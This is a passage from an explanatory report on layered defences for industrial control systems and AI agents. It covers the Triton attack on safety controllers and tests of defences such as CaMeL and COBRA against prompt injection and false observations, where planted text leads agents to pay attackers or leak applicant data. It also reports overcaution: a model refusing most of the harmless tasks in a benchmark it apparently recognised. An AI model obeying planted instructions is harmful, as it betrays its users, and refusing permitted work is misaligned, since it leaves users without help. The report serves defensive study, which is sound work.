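or 1 in 1,000. If the same attacks defeat all three, the share is 1 in 10, and two of the safeguards add nothing.

Most defences lie somewhere in between. Let *c* be the share of attacks that defeat all three safeguards through a common cause, such as a stolen password that works on every device. Let *q* be the chance that any one safeguard fails against the other attacks. The share that gets through is

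*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³.

Suppose *c* is 1 per cent and *q* is about 9.1 per cent, so that each safeguard still stops 90 per cent of attacks overall. Then 1.07 per cent of attacks get through all three, nearly eleven times as many as before. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower this only to 1.01 per cent, whereas removing the common cause would lower it to less than 0.1 per cent.

The American attacks of 2026 show how two defences can fail from a common cause. The controllers' project files held both shutdown logic and alarm logic, so hackers who could rewrite those files could disable both.

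### Layers in a plant

The table shows what each layer does about the two kinds of environment attack.

| Layer | False observations | Altered world state | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers kept off the internet | Blocks those sent over the internet | Blocks changes made over the internet | Intruders who use another route |
| Switch that blocks new programs | Blocks those that need a changed program | Blocks the removal of protective logic | False readings from the sensors |
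| Independent sensors | Expose them | Expose it if they measure what changed | An attacker who can alter every sensor |
| Safety system | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Harm within its limits, or an attack on the system itself |
| Mechanical limits | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Physical tampering, or a danger they were not built for |
| Manual operation | Helps if staff can check the process themselves | Helps if staff notice the change | Staff who trust a false picture |

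In its 2026 advisory, the FBI tells plants to disconnect controllers from the public internet and route any remote access through a secure gateway. Mobile modems need protection too, since in one case the hackers had set up remote access through a victim's modem. This layer would have stopped many of the American attacks, but not Boden's radio messages at Maroochy or Stuxnet, which Hemsley and Fisher note could spread on removable drives.

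Some controllers have a physical switch that prevents remote changes to their program when set to "run". The FBI advises leaving it there except during updates. Staff should check the program before they turn the switch to "run", because this locks in whatever program is loaded, including one that a hacker has altered.

An independent sensor is most useful if it measures something different from the first. In the tank example, a second level gauge would reveal that the first had frozen. But if the tank had a hole in its wall, both gauges would correctly read 2.5 m, and a water sensor in the yard would reveal the leak.

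A safety system has its own controllers, and ideally its own sensors and valves, so it can shut the plant down even when the main controller receives false readings. It does not prevent damage, such as slow wear, that occurs while the plant stays within the safety system's limits.

Mechanical limits are harder to defeat with false data because they don't use sensor readings. In a spring-loaded relief valve, the gas pressure itself pushes the valve open. If Langner is right that false measurements kept the exhaust valves at Natanz shut, spring-loaded valves would have opened, because they respond to the real pressure.

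Manual operation is the last layer of defence, and it depends on what staff know. In Slowik's account of the Kyiv attack, the attackers were counting on operators to restore power by hand. Plants also need a way back to automatic control, so the FBI recommends keeping tested copies of each controller's program offline and checking that they contain no malicious logic. Hemsley and Fisher similarly conclude from Stuxnet that plants must be able to detect an attack and recover from it, because they cannot keep every attacker out.

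### Triton: an attack on the safety system

In 2017, attackers took over Schneider Electric safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, altered the controllers' built-in software in memory. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), this gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

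The attackers used Triton in June and again in August. In August, several safety controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut down automatically. The FBI says bugs in Triton caused the anomaly. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) says the safety system shut the plant down when a check of its code failed. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the security company FireEye also linked the shutdown to the code in redundant units. On these accounts, the plant shut down because of a fault in the safety system rather than a dangerous process.

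Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* says the safety system "behaved as it was supposed to". Shutting down was the correct response when the code failed the check. But the attackers had already got their software onto the controllers, and a version without the bugs might have gone unnoticed. The plant's escape is therefore weak evidence that its safety system could withstand this kind of attack.

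US prosecutors said the attackers designed Triton to stop the safety system from working, according to TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*. Damage also required the plant to enter an unsafe condition, as the FBI points out, and until then the plant could have run normally without protection. Operators would have been right to keep it running if the safety system had been sound, so a successful attack would have changed the conditions that justified their decision. The case is mixed because the attackers reprogrammed the safety controllers to do this.

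The safety system was also less independent than it should have been. The attackers got into the company's office network, moved from there into the control network, and then reached the safety system. A single intrusion could therefore threaten both the normal controls and the safety system meant to protect the plant if those controls failed.

The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks, with a one-way gateway for any data that other systems need from them. It also recommends keeping the safety controllers in locked cabinets and showing an alarm on operators' screens whenever someone turns a controller's key to the position that allows programming. Schneider Electric fixed the flaw in 2018, but older controllers were still in use four years later. The attackers had gone back into a file server after the August shutdown to collect information on how the plant had responded.

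### Least privilege for AI agents

An AI agent has least privilege if it has only the tools and permissions its task requires. This restriction protects against false facts as well as planted instructions, because an agent without access to a payment tool can't pay anyone, whatever it believes. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, argue that an agent's safety on the web depends largely on which tools it may call, because most of its real effects come from tool calls.

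Broad permissions are easy to write but allow many attacks. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested a defence called COBRA against 19 attacks that tried to make agents send unauthorised requests to websites. When COBRA restricted only which sites the agent could contact, 14 attacks succeeded, all by misusing a site the agent was allowed to visit. When it also restricted what the agent could do on each site, none succeeded. For example, an agent allowed to comment on one software project could no longer add an access key to another.

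Permissions this detailed take work to write and maintain. Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate them automatically with high accuracy. The permissions also can't exclude an action that the task requires, and many data injections misuse such an action, for example by making a shopping agent click the wrong button.

### CaMeL: keeping outside text away from the choice of actions

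CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses two language models. The first, a planner, reads the user's request and writes a short program containing every step, without seeing the emails or web pages the program will fetch. The second extracts values from that material but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules before making it.

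Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Maria's latest email. The program finds the email, gets the amount and account number from the second model, and makes one payment. If the email also contains an order to forward the user's files, the order has no effect, because the program has no step for forwarding files. But if planted text leads the second model to return the attacker's account number, the program pays the attacker. A rule against paying accounts whose numbers come from emails would prevent this, but it would also block payment of the genuine invoice.

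The main tests of CaMeL confirm that it completes fewer ordinary tasks when its rules are on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran it with two models on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. With the rules off, CaMeL completed 67 per cent of ordinary tasks with one model and 71 per cent with the other, and five of 622 attacks succeeded. With the rules on, none of 588 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 37.5 per cent of tasks with either model. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. This version stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

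These results support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, but not the claim that it does so "while maintaining comparable task performance". The security figures also need some caution. *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation because leading models already resist the benchmark's standard attacks without any added defence. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the strict version's perfect result against forged data is better evidence of security, though that version also completed far fewer tasks.

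Such designs cannot protect against all false information. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment. Garby and colleagues consider this outside the scope of defences that track where data came from. The software can either block all payments based on the file, which makes the task impossible, or allow them, as the user asked.

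### When secure parts make an insecure system

Agents that are protected separately can still be vulnerable when they work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Planted text in the applicant database passed safely through two agents as data. The coordinating agent then included the text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

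The researchers' remedy keeps instructions and data in separate channels when one agent calls another. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channels. In a different test, of ordinary work, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so they may keep shrinking as models improve.

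Agents that operate a computer through its screen need plans with many branches, because the planner can't predict what will appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept up to 57 per cent of leading models' performance. An attacker cannot add steps to the plan, but a false observation can still send the agent down the wrong branch. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to a malicious site.

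Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks. One compared the screen with the page's underlying code, but it was of limited use against fake cookie notices. The other used a second model to check the first model's answer, but small changes to an advertisement's pixels could make a wrong answer look right to the second model. Both checks examined a page that the attacker could partly write, so they were not independent of the attack.

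When Zingrillo and colleagues later tested such attacks, the attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 cases against an ordinary agent and in 65 against the adapted CaMeL, so fixing the plan made almost no difference. Before the agent sees any outside material, COBRA also fixes which destinations and values each branch may use. It stopped all 199 attacks in the full test and kept 97 per cent of the adapted CaMeL's performance on harmless tasks. The researchers designed both the defence and the test. COBRA limits the effects of false observations but does not check whether an observation is true.

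### Limits on payments and deletions

A spending limit works in the same way, since it applies whether an agent overpays because of a planted order or a forged invoice. It needs to cover the total as well as each payment. If an agent may pay up to $100 at a time with no other limit, an attacker who can trigger 50 payments can take $5,000. With a daily limit of *D*, an attack that goes unnoticed for *n* days can take at most

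*D* × *n*.

A limit on a total is harder to enforce than a limit on one action, because something must keep count. COBRA does not count repeated operations that are individually permitted, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL for having no explicit way to state rules that cover a whole run. COBRA also can't enforce a maximum price if a shop's checkout request lists only the items and the total appears only on the screen. A bank or card company is better placed to enforce the limit, since it knows the amount of every payment and doesn't rely on what the agent reports.

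The equivalent for deletions is to make them reversible. If the storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days and the agent has no permission to empty the bin, the user has a month to notice the mistake. Neither kind of limit helps once a file has leaked.

### Asking the user to confirm

People who are asked to approve each of an agent's risky actions may start approving requests without reading them if they receive many. This is known as approval fatigue, and it can weaken human approval as a last layer of defence. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. On average, the user would approve harmless requests for about 250 days before a harmful one arrived, and would have had little practice at spotting it.

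Even a careful, rested reader may approve a harmful action if the agent's explanation repeats forged data, as it did in the study by Choi and colleagues. That study did not measure fatigue, and it is uncertain how much fatigue adds to the problem.

It is better to ask the user for information that the attacker can't supply. COBRA's planner asks the user for a missing value, such as a delivery address, before the agent reads anything from outside. It did so for 20 of 22 requests that lacked a necessary value, and asked no unnecessary questions for 11 complete requests. In a further test with simulated users, the agent finished 10 of 11 harmless tasks when the user provided the value, and no attacks succeeded. When the user instead told the agent to use the address on file, it stopped without completing any of the 11.

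User confirmation therefore protects against false facts mainly when the user contributes something. The other layers differ in how much they depend on the agent's beliefs.

| Layer | Planted instructions | False facts |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Blocks actions the task doesn't need | Blocks actions the task doesn't need |
| CaMeL's fixed plan | Prevents new steps | Little protection |
| Rules on where data came from | Block forbidden uses of outside data | Block forbidden uses of outside data |
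| Limits on payments and deletions | Reduce the harm | Reduce the harm |
| Approval by the user | Works if the user sees the real action | Works if the user can check the facts elsewhere |

### Official guidance

Governments have begun to advise plants that want to use AI. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other bodies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published joint guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes.

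The guidance has four principles, the first of which is to understand the risks that AI brings to a plant, according to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025). CISO Insights' *Secure by Design* says the principles also cover building in oversight and failsafe practices. CISA's two examples of the risks are a model of the process that becomes less accurate over time and AI that leads a plant to bypass its safety processes. Bypassing those processes would remove a layer of defence even without an attacker, so an AI system in a plant should have no control over the safety system that protects against its mistakes.

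David C's blog post on prompt injection for the National Cyber Security Centre gives a similar reason to limit what a misled agent can do: some risk will always remain. The most detailed recent advice for plants is the FBI's 2026 advisory.

### The cost of stopping

Shutting down can itself cause harm. Triton kept the refinery closed for several days, according to an American government advisory reproduced in Vulners' *Actions to Take Today to Protect Energy Sector Networks*. The attackers apparently caused that shutdown by accident, but others could cause one deliberately. In a pure environment attack on the safeguard, someone could lift the tank's float switch, which would stop the pump just as high water would and could leave a town without water.

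Engineers can reduce needless shutdowns by requiring sensors to agree. Suppose each sensor, independently of the others, has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real danger when one occurs.

| Sensors needed to shut the plant down | Chance of a needless shutdown | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
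| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring any two of three sensors to agree reduces both risks, but only if the sensors are independent. An attacker who can alter two of them can cause a shutdown or prevent one.

What counts as safe also depends on the process. A refinery can usually stop safely, but stopping a heating system in a Ukrainian winter causes the harm that the defences are meant to prevent, and a hospital can't treat a power cut as a safe state. Such systems need a fallback that keeps providing a reduced service, which is another reason to preserve manual operation.

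AI agents can also cause harm by stopping. An agent that cancels a flight and then halts before booking the replacement leaves its user worse off than if it had never begun. Attackers can exploit this. In tests, forged warnings have made some agents abandon legitimate tasks. Excessive caution is a problem even without an attack. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in one of the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who suspect that the model recognised features of a security benchmark.

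One way to reduce the number of tasks lost to blocking is to help a blocked agent find another permitted way to finish, as *APPA* does. In one test, none of 720 attacks succeeded, and agents completed between 64.2 and 76.7 per cent of their tasks. In another, removing one of *APPA*'s two recovery mechanisms cut completion to 35.0 per cent, and removing the other cut it to 56.5 per cent. Attacks still failed in both cases, so blocking alone was enough for security in that test, but the agents needed a way to recover to remain useful.
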